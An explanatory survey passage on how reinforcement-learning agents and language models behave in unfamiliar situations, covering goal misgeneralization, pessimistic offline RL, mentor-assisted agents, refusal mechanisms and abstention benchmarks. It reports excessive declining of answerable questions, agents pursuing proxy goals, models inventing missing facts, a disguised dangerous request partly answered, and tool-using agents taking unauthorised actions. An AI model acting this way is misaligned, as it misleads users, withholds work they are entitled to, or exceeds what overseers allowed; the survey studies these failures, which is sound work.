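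Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, which learns to predict future reward and guides the policy's training. On 950 images, its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere and highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, even though the critic's prediction fell once the agent had passed. The policy had learned to move right, which matched neither the critic's predictions nor the true reward.

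None of this resembles a drift towards an average prediction. When the coin is moved, the level still contains the wall, which was associated with high reward in training, so the critic receives a strong signal. The networks that overestimated people's ages from noisy photographs probably failed for a similar reason.

More varied training helps if it varies the right feature, which in these tests was the position of the coin or cheese. In Langosco and colleagues' tests, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze failure was harder to fix, because agents kept relying on the cheese's usual position until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

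### Sixteen agents and a longer platform

Agents trained identically can also perform very differently once the situation changes. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, trained 16 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard task called Cartpole. The networks differed only in their random seeds, and all 16 earned high rewards on the training platform, which ran from −2.4 to 2.4. The researchers then placed the cart at the centre of a much longer, shifted platform, with positions of up to 10 units from the origin. Across 20,000 runs, 11 of the 16 networks earned low or mediocre rewards.

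The pole and cart obey the same physics at every position, so a network that did not use the position could have balanced the pole just as well. The new positions were also larger than any in training, and the outputs of ReLU networks tend to change linearly under this kind of shift.

In two other tasks, failures were fewer but still common. Four of 16 agents failed to drive a car out of a valley when the car started farther away and had to climb higher. Nine of 16 agents that control internet traffic did poorly when the initial sending rate could reach eight times the link's capacity, compared with at most 1.5 times in training.

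Amir and colleagues used disagreement between the networks to find the bad ones. For each pair, a verification program searched the whole range of permitted inputs for the largest difference between their outputs. The researchers repeatedly discarded the quarter of the networks with the highest average disagreement. This left three networks in Cartpole, all good, and removed every bad network in the other two tasks as well. The method assumes that correct networks resemble each other while faulty ones err in different ways.

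That assumption would fail in CoinRun, where agents trained from different random seeds all ran past the coin. They would probably pass an agreement test, just as an ensemble of reward models can't reveal an error that every member makes. The verification also takes a lot of computation (48,000 queries for the small Cartpole networks), and someone must specify the range of inputs in advance.

### Why average values do not make a sequence safe

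The CIFAR-10 agent abstains when its predictions revert to the average because abstaining has the best average reward. In a long task, the action with the best average reward may be harmful in the current situation. Suppose a car learned to drive on clear roads, where keeping its speed earned an average reward of 1 and braking earned 0.2. If its reward model reverts completely to these averages when a fallen tree appears, it still predicts a higher reward for keeping speed, so the car doesn't brake.

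Small risks also add up. An agent that avoids disaster with 99% probability at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 100 steps.

A further problem comes from the way agents learn to plan. They usually predict an action's value, meaning the total reward that will follow it, with later rewards counting less. In Q-learning, a common method, the training target for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

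$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $Q$ is the network's own value prediction and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The target thus includes a prediction by the network that is being trained. If that prediction is too high, the network learns to predict too high a value for the previous step, and the error passes back along the sequence. Taking the maximum makes this worse, because it selects whichever action the network overrates most.

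Suppose a value network ignores its inputs and outputs the same number $v$ for everything, and the average reward per step is $\bar r$. Training moves $v$ towards $\bar r + \gamma v$, where $\gamma$ is the discount, so $v$ settles at $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, the value of earning the average reward for ever. With an average reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, that is 100. A network that had fully reverted to this constant would predict 100 even one step before a crash.

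Now suppose the network overrates some untried action by just 1 point in every situation. The value of the recorded actions then settles at

$$v = \frac{\bar r + \gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

with $\delta = 1$, which gives 199 instead of 100. An error of 1 point on the untried action has raised the values of all the other actions by 99.

An agent that can practise will eventually try an action it overrates and learn its true value, but an offline agent learns only from a fixed record and can't correct its errors this way. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* measured the resulting errors on recordings of the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The table shows predicted value minus true value. The ensemble columns use the lowest prediction from several value networks, and BEAR is a method that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

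| Recordings | Lowest of 2 | Lowest of 20 | BEAR | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 | −43 |
| Mixed | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 | −11 |
| Medium | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 | −7 |

Four or five reward models were enough to prevent much of the damage when each model scored a single answer. When agents acted over many steps, even the lowest of 20 predictions was far too high, probably because each round of learning copied the remaining errors into the next.

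### Lowering the value of missing actions

Conservative Q-learning was the only method in that comparison whose estimates stayed below the true values. Its extra training term lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the record. If each situation has its own table of values, one update gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

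where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the share of the record in which someone or something took that action.

Suppose the record contains action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while the new policy chooses B 90% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the update lowers the value of B by 8 and raises the value of A by about 0.9, so the policy's expected value falls by about 7.1. The update would not lower the expected value of a policy that copied the record exactly.

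As the example shows, an individual action can still be overrated, because the lower bound covers only the policy's expected value. A simpler version, without the term that raises recorded actions, gives a lower bound for every action but underestimates much more. On the medium hopper recordings, its average value was 157 too low, compared with 7 for the full version.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains why the penalty mostly affects the intended actions, those missing from the data. The ordinary training loss keeps the values of recorded actions near their targets, but nothing does this for missing actions, so the penalty can lower their values.

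The guarantee holds only if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh sampling error, and the analysis assumes for simplicity that every action has some probability in the record. The proofs cover tables, linear models and some kinds of neural network, but not deep networks in general. The lower bound also applies only to situations in the record, so it protects an agent from untried actions in familiar situations. Reversion, however, concerns a network's predictions in unfamiliar situations, which the trained policy may well encounter in use.

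An agent that stays close to the record can do badly if the record is poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert recordings with random behaviour and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the random share grew. This may be because the penalty in the formula rises as the expert's action becomes rarer in the record. For a policy that always chooses that action in some situation, the penalty is $1/0.5 - 1 = 1$ if the action makes up half of the record there, and 9 if it makes up a tenth.

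### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

An agent that is pessimistic about anything outside its recorded data can be safe even if its rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods. On some hopper datasets, policies trained on these wrong rewards stayed upright longer than the recorded behaviour had, and occasionally did better than policies trained on the true rewards.

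The agent learns to stay upright, even though no reward penalizes falling, because of where the recordings stop. The recording of a hopper ends when it falls, so a short recording usually means a fall. A pessimistic method treats whatever comes after the end as very bad. Suppose every recorded reward is 0, the discount is 0.99, and the method gives anything outside the record a value of −100. Falling after 20 steps is then worth $0.99^{20} \times (-100)$, or about −82, while staying up for 200 steps is worth about −13.

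The pessimism has to be strong enough that, even under the wrong rewards, falling is worth less than staying upright. If each step upright earned −1, staying up forever and falling after 20 steps would both be worth −100. Staying upright would be better only if the value assigned outside the record were lower still.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method in effect maximises the given reward under the constraint that it stays within the recorded data over the long term. This is more demanding than copying recorded actions one at a time, because a recorded action may lead towards a fall. The learned policy performs well if every policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward is also nearly optimal for the true one, a condition they call positive data bias. They also assume that the data cover everything the best policy would do.

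In the experiments, success with wrong rewards depended heavily on this bias. Two strongly pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI, did well with wrong rewards on recordings in which longer runs were better runs. They also did well on recordings by experts, since the only way to stay within those is to act like an expert. On more varied recordings of the hopper and of a walking robot, policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on true ones, because a policy could stay within the recordings in many ways, not all of them good. For a running robot called the half-cheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones. In most of these cases, agents trained on wrong rewards did no better than imitation.

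More varied data can therefore make an offline agent less safe when its rewards are unreliable. Varied training helped in CoinRun, where the reward was correct and the agent needed examples that distinguished the coin from the wall.

If the record contains only safe situations and some safe policy can stay within them, then according to the theory a pessimistic agent will very probably stay safe, whatever the rewards. In a preliminary test on a safety benchmark, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step that had incurred a safety cost and then trained as usual. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised method for each task, except in tasks that involved moving in a circle. For the hopper and the walker, they had also removed the final steps of falls before training on wrong rewards. The agents' safety therefore came partly from decisions about what to keep in the record.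 Li and colleagues warn that if a record is biased against what the user wants, even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour.

### Learning to choose the cautious action

Offline pessimism keeps an agent within situations it has seen. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues studied agents that had to act in situations they had never seen, and wanted them to work out for themselves which action was cautious. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025; the figures here are from the 2021 version.

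The first task resembles the CIFAR-10 task. An agent looks at a handwritten digit and can name one of ten digits or ask for help. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and asking for help always earns 0.25. After training, the agent gets pictures of clothing or letters.

Full reversion would make the agent ask for help, since naming any particular digit earns only about 0.1 on average. But an agent that followed a single reward network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures. Partial reversion is nearly useless with these rewards because a prediction for the best digit that starts at 1 must drift 83% of the way to 0.1 before asking for help has the higher predicted reward. In the CIFAR-10 task, which has a penalty of 4 for errors, a drift of 22% is enough.

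Mohammedalamen and colleagues instead trained 2,000 reward networks on the same digits, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. They then built a policy over 100 rounds. In each round, they drew $N$ networks at random, scored the current policy with each, and improved the policy against the $k$ networks that gave it the lowest reward. Setting $k = 1$ and $N = 20$ optimises the policy for nearly the worst case, while setting $k = N$ optimises it for the average.

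Suppose three networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 for labelling a picture of a boot as "1", and all three predict 0.25 for asking for help. An agent that uses the average prediction answers "1", because the average of 0.5 is higher than 0.25. A worst-case agent uses the lowest prediction for each action, so it asks for help. The three predictions for help are the same because its reward never varied in training. Each network can fit a constant reward with only the bias in its final layer, and training that favours small weights removes any dependence on the picture.

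The table shows how often agents asked for help when the researchers optimised the policy separately for each picture. The single-network figures for clothing and letters are calculated from the reported ratios.

| Agent | Digits | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | almost never | about 2% | about 1% |
| Worst of 10 | 1% | not stated | not stated |
| Worst of 20 | 2% | 89% | 68% |

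When the most cautious agent classified a letter as a digit, the letter usually looked like a digit, such as "o", "s" or "l". All the agents classified 96% to 99% of ordinary test digits correctly.

Caution was much weaker when one policy had to cover all the new pictures at once. The worst-of-20 agent then asked for help on 29% of the clothing and about 6% of the letters. Here the method selects the network with the lowest total reward over all pictures, and a network that gives low rewards on one boot may give high rewards on another.

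The second task removes the help action and shows a kind of caution that average predictions can't produce. If the agent names digit $a$, it earns $a+1$ when right and $-(a+2)/9$ when wrong. Naming "9" can therefore earn 10 or lose 1.22, while naming "0" can earn 1 or lose 0.22. When all digits are equally common, every answer averages −0.1, so a fully reverted reward model predicts the same reward for all of them. The worst-case agents systematically chose lower digits when shown clothing, which limited the possible loss.

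In the third task, help is available for only some pictures, and each picture shows whether it is. Asking for help earns 0.05 when help is available and −1.22 when it is not. If help were available half the time, asking would earn about −0.59 on average, so a model that had fully reverted to average predictions would never ask. The worst-case agents often asked for help on clothing when help was available. Otherwise, they never asked and chose low digits.

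The researchers also repeated the first task with slightly noisy rewards and less training data. With 1% of the digits, making the policy more pessimistic didn't make it more cautious, because the networks hadn't learned that the reward for asking was reliable. With 10%, pessimism increased caution even more than it had with all the data. An agent needs to know enough about the safe action before pessimism will make it choose that action.

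In the last task, which requires planning, an agent drives a car on a two-lane road between ditches. It earns 1 for each space it moves forward, and loses 2 for each ditch space and twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but some appear on the road in the test. Agents that optimised the average reward almost always drove at full speed in the test. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. Some of the 2,000 networks had learned to predict a penalty for hitting obstacles anywhere, and the worst-case method gave those networks more influence.

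The method has also been proven to approach the best worst-case policy as the number of rounds grows. For the 100 rounds in the digit task, however, the bound allows a gap of about 1.6 points at 95% confidence. Rewards in that task range only from 0 to 1, so the evidence for caution there comes from the experiments, not the theorem. The method assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about rewards. The method also stores a separate policy entry for every situation, so it would need substantial changes for larger tasks.

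### Pessimism about the whole world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption that the agent knows how the world works. Their agent is a mathematical idealisation with unlimited computing power. It starts with a list of possible world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the full history so far, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a level $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among them:

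$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in world-model $\nu$ and $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of selected models.

For example, suppose one model has a probability of 60% and another has 38%. A new action is worth 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and a familiar action is worth 0.5 in both. With $\beta = 0.5$, the agent considers only the first model and tries the new action. With $\beta = 0.95$, it considers both and chooses the familiar one.

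Such an agent would learn little alone because it avoids anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. To decide when, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs and uses them to estimate the value the mentor would achieve. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

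Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world-model. The constant $c_E$ compares it with the initial probability of a variant in which all rewards become 0 for ever once $E$ happens. Until $E$ happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can rule out the variant. If $\beta$ is high enough, the variant stays among the selected models, so the worst-case value of causing $E$ is 0 and the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or even recognise it as bad.

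The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model starts with a probability of 1% and the variant is a thousand times less probable, a 95% guarantee needs $\beta = 0.9999995$. A long initial period under the mentor's control would lower the required $\beta$ by raising the probability of the true model. At 50%, $\beta = 0.999975$ would be enough.

The theorem also assumes that the true world is on the list, that a program can detect the event within certain limits on time and memory, and that true rewards always stay above some positive minimum. It doesn't rule out the agent repeating a harmful event that has already happened, or the mentor causing a new one. The performance results don't cover how long learning takes. The agent can run only with very simple sets of world-models, so the work shows what pessimism could achieve in principle.

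### Staying close to an imitator

It follows from the same theorem that, with enough pessimism, the agent will very probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program can recognise such actions within the same limits. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback serves a similar purpose, and it returns the policy to the reference policy if the predicted reward is constant. But the reference policy is only a model's imitation of people.

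*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows why this difference matters when the reference policy is a Bayesian imitator, which averages over many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves. In a novel setting, the demonstrations can't rule out every hypothesis under which the demonstrator would act strangely, so the imitator gives a non-negligible probability to actions the demonstrator would never take.

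The KL penalty is then weak. If the reference policy gives an action probability $q$, a policy that always takes that action has a divergence of $\log(1/q)$ from it at that step. With the demonstrator as the reference, $q$ would be 0, so the divergence would be infinite and no reward could outweigh the penalty. If the imitator is the reference and gives the action a probability of 1%, the divergence is 4.6. With $\beta$, now the strength of the KL penalty, set to 0.5, the penalty is 2.3 points of reward.

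The penalty per action can fall further over many steps. After one strange action with a probability of 1%, a Bayesian imitator shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted it, so it may give a second strange action a probability of 50% and a third 90%. The divergence for all three is then about 5.4, compared with 13.8 for three independent actions of 1% each. A long strange plan may therefore incur little more penalty than its first step. This risk would remain even if the reward model reverted to average predictions, because the agent needs only one plan whose predicted reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

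### When to ask for help

If a human takes over when the agent is unsure, the agent doesn't have to rely on an imitator in novel settings, but it needs a way to decide when to ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) treats the agent's reward at each step as its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent aims to maximise the product of these chances while asking a mentor a limited number of questions.

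Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, any method either keeps asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. They also give a method for cases where the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and the agent can apply an answer to similar situations. Over long periods, this method's rate of asking approaches zero and its safety approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to tasks in which actions change later situations and some mistakes are permanent.

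Unlike Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, these don't require the agent to consider every possible world, but they do depend on a measure of similarity under which similar situations call for similar actions. A CoinRun level with a moved coin looks almost the same as a training level, so an agent that asked for help only in situations that looked unfamiliar would probably run past the coin without asking.

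## Observations of general-purpose language models

Released chat models often admit that they don't know something. Developers trained them to, and the behavior depends on fairly narrow cues, such as whether a name is familiar. They often make something up when a question looks ordinary but has no answer, or when a name is familiar but the model lacks the facts.

### Two defaults for one unknown name

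Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces this habit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they mapped how these features affected one another and the model's next word. They then tested the map by strengthening or weakening some features and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

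One prompt was the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", about a person the model didn't know. Given this as plain text, the model completed it with "pickleball". When the researchers asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, the model apologised and declined to name one.

In the chat, sports features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that are active in any chat switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also push it towards declining, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

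Forcing the features had roughly the expected effects. The model named seemingly random sports for Batkin, including chess, when the known-answer features were turned up. It sometimes answered the Jordan question with words such as "Hypothetical" when they were turned down.

An example with invented numbers shows how this mechanism can fail. Suppose the default adds 2 points in favour of declining, a fully recognised name subtracts 5, and the model declines if the total is above 0. If the name is unknown, the total stays at 2 and the model declines. If the name is fully recognised (a total of −3) or recognised at half strength (−0.5), the model answers, even if it does not know the particular fact.

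When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When the question was about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

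The map of these features is incomplete. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers also chose examples on which their method had worked.

### How the default resembles reversion

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that are active in every chat act much like the constants in Kang and colleagues' explanation of reversion. They determine the response unless a strong enough signal of familiarity overrides them.

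The defaults differ mainly in where they come from. The optimal constant solution follows from the training labels and the loss, without anyone choosing it. The "pickleball" answer is closer to this kind of default, because a sentence of that form usually ends with the name of a sport, and a model that has no information about the person predicts best by naming a plausible one. Fine-tuning then trained the model to apologise instead. The same gap in knowledge can therefore produce a guess or an admission of ignorance, depending on the training, as it did in the TriviaQA experiments with relabelled answers.

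The trigger is also narrower, because it depends on whether the model recognises a name or topic rather than on how unusual the whole input is. A bizarre question about Michael Jordan would presumably still activate the features that suppress caution. The researchers also did not compare the model's outputs with an optimal constant solution, so their work supports an analogy with reversion but does not measure reversion itself.

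The default is reversed for dangerous requests, and the model complies unless features for particular dangers activate more general features for harmful requests. When researchers disguised a dangerous request, the model began to answer and refused only after it had restated the request in its own words. An unusual input can therefore make a model less cautious about harm even when it makes the model more cautious about facts.

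### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. It drew the questions from 20 datasets and sorted them into six kinds. In the table, the question about the dog comes from the paper and the other examples are invented.

| Kind | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? |
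| False premise | The question assumes something false | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won the latest election? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Is tea better than coffee? |
| Underspecified context | A necessary detail is missing | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kg, if its weight is unknown? |
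| Underspecified intent | The question is unclear | How far is Springfield? |

Abstaining includes asking for clarification or pointing out a false assumption in the question. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model led on every dataset. Size made almost no difference, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar recall. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, and the comparisons between versions of the same model are more useful.

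Two of these comparisons isolate the effect of training for reasoning, which teaches a model to write out long chains of steps before it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the ordinary chat models they were made from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on.

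Some of the mathematics tests were ordinary problems with everything before the final question deleted. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its recall on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

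In checkpoints from the open Tülu 3 project, supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in this last stage favour definite answers. They also suggest that the supervised data contained few questions with missing context, in which case the models had little chance to learn a cautious default for such questions.

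Reversion would not have helped much with these questions, because an unanswerable question can look familiar. A mathematics problem with one number missing looks like thousands of problems in the training data. Similarly, the CoinRun level with a moved coin looked like the levels used in training.

The models may still have had the information they needed, since they often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a confident final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that the internal activity of reasoning models reflects whether a problem is solvable, even when they answer an unsolvable one. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered inputs, such as a price question in lira instead of dollars. Internal features predicted whether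 the models were right better than output confidence did. The useful features were those that had caused the correct answers on familiar inputs. Developers could use such signals to decide when a model should abstain, but the paper did not test this.

In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt that described when to abstain led both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain more often when they should, without many additional false alarms. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

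### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues proved that guessing beats abstaining when "I don't know" earns nothing. This result matters because such grading is common. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score below a reasonable-looking answer that contains an invented fact.

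Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets four right.

| Model | No penalty for errors | 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 64 | 28 |

A developer who wants to top a ranking that doesn't penalise wrong answers will prefer the second model. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few specialised tests for made-up answers can't change this while most of the well-known tests still reward guessing. They therefore want the well-known tests to state a penalty for wrong answers. A model that adjusted its answers to the stated penalty could then do best whatever level of caution a test called for, whereas no single model can do so if the penalty is hidden.

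Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not test their argument by training models under different grading schemes. The Tülu 3 result fits the argument, since abstention fell when training began to reward only correct answers. But stating a penalty may not be enough, since doing so had almost no effect on the released models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the incentive to guess is more direct when a benchmark is also used for training. In a GRPO group of eight with two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average reward is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above it and the other six are 0.25 below it, so training discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. But a guess is sometimes right and rewarded, while "I don't know" never is, like abstaining in the classifier that had no label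 for it.

The same paper cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions, and in 57% of those on virology. Declining to answer might be the best response to a faulty question, but it still receives no credit.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to penalise wrong guesses. The test originally had 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

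When *AA-Omniscience* launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led on the same version of the test with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' page for the test. Artificial Analysis had by then also included the test in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models, so at least one prominent ranking had begun to penalise guessing.

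Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) leaves out questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly (68%). The difference between its accuracy and its net score implies that it gets about 22% wrong and leaves only about 10% unanswered or partly answered.

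The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. For Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, the rate is 22/32, or about 69%, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one. Carbon's published rate is 11%, which implies it is right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%.

The table uses these shares to calculate what each model would score under different penalties if its answers stayed the same.

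| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | −20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 40 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. With the penalty from the CIFAR-10 task, it would score lower than a model that declined every question.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing little, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. It must therefore have answered at most about half of the questions correctly and left most of the rest unanswered or partly answered. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

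These results don't show what models do without instructions. The prompt, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tells them to say so if they don't know the answer, as this is better than being wrong. Even with that advice, the models differ greatly in how often they guess. The test also doesn't measure how far each question is from a model's training data, so it can't show whether caution increases with unfamiliarity.

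### Declining too much

Models with similar knowledge can have quite different defaults. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of people, places and other entities, first checks whether a response matches a description of the entity. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each matched it 38.8% of the time. Llama gave a wrong description in 30% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, so Llama abstained about 31% of the time and Gemma about 2.5%.

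Other models declined about half of the questions (55.93% for GPT-oss-20B, 49.67% for GPT-5-Mini and 49.40% for Claude Sonnet 4). *KGHaluBench* treats this as excessive caution because it makes the models less useful, but declining is a mistake only if the model would have answered correctly. Forcing an answer can test this, as Che and colleagues did with the easy questions their model had stopped answering.

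In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), researchers told older models to abstain when they lacked evidence, and included questions the models could answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, but they declined 10% of the answerable questions. The test had only 50 questions, and the reported accuracy of 96% to 98% implies one or two mistakes per model. In *AbstentionBench*, most abstentions were appropriate, so unnecessary abstention does not seem to have been a general problem in models of that time.

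Refusing a harmless request is a different fault from reverting to caution on unfamiliar inputs, because the model may know exactly how to respond. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, which produce a toxic gas, although it would advertise either one alone. A model that refused whenever it detected that combination would also refuse to write a leaflet warning people not to mix the two. That refusal would come from recognising something familiar, so it would not be evidence of reversion.

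### Agents with tools

An agent that can use a web browser or access a company's files can do more harm by acting when it should stop than a chatbot can by guessing. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported cases in which such agents took actions no one had authorised, so evidently the agents did not reliably stop in unusual situations.

These cases can't test reversion, however, because nobody measured how unfamiliar the situations were to the agents. Reversion is expected only in unfamiliar situations, but an agent may overstep in one that closely resembles its training, for example because training rewarded it for getting past obstacles.

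There was also no comparison group. An agent that stops and asks for instructions rarely causes an incident worth reporting. If agents met 1,000 strange situations, stopped in 990 and overstepped in ten, the incident reports would describe the ten. The reports would look the same if agents had met only ten strange situations and overstepped in all of them.

Reverting to average predictions would not always lead to inaction, as the example of the car and the fallen tree showed. How an agent with tools behaves would depend on the tasks its developer trained it on, including how often stopping was the right choice.

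A proper test would give agents the same task in several versions, from familiar to very strange, with the same tools and permissions. Developers could measure strangeness with an out-of-distribution score like the one Kang and colleagues used, then count how often agents stopped, asked for help or overstepped in each version. Outside evaluators could run the tasks, but they rarely have access to the training data, so they would need the developer's help to measure strangeness.
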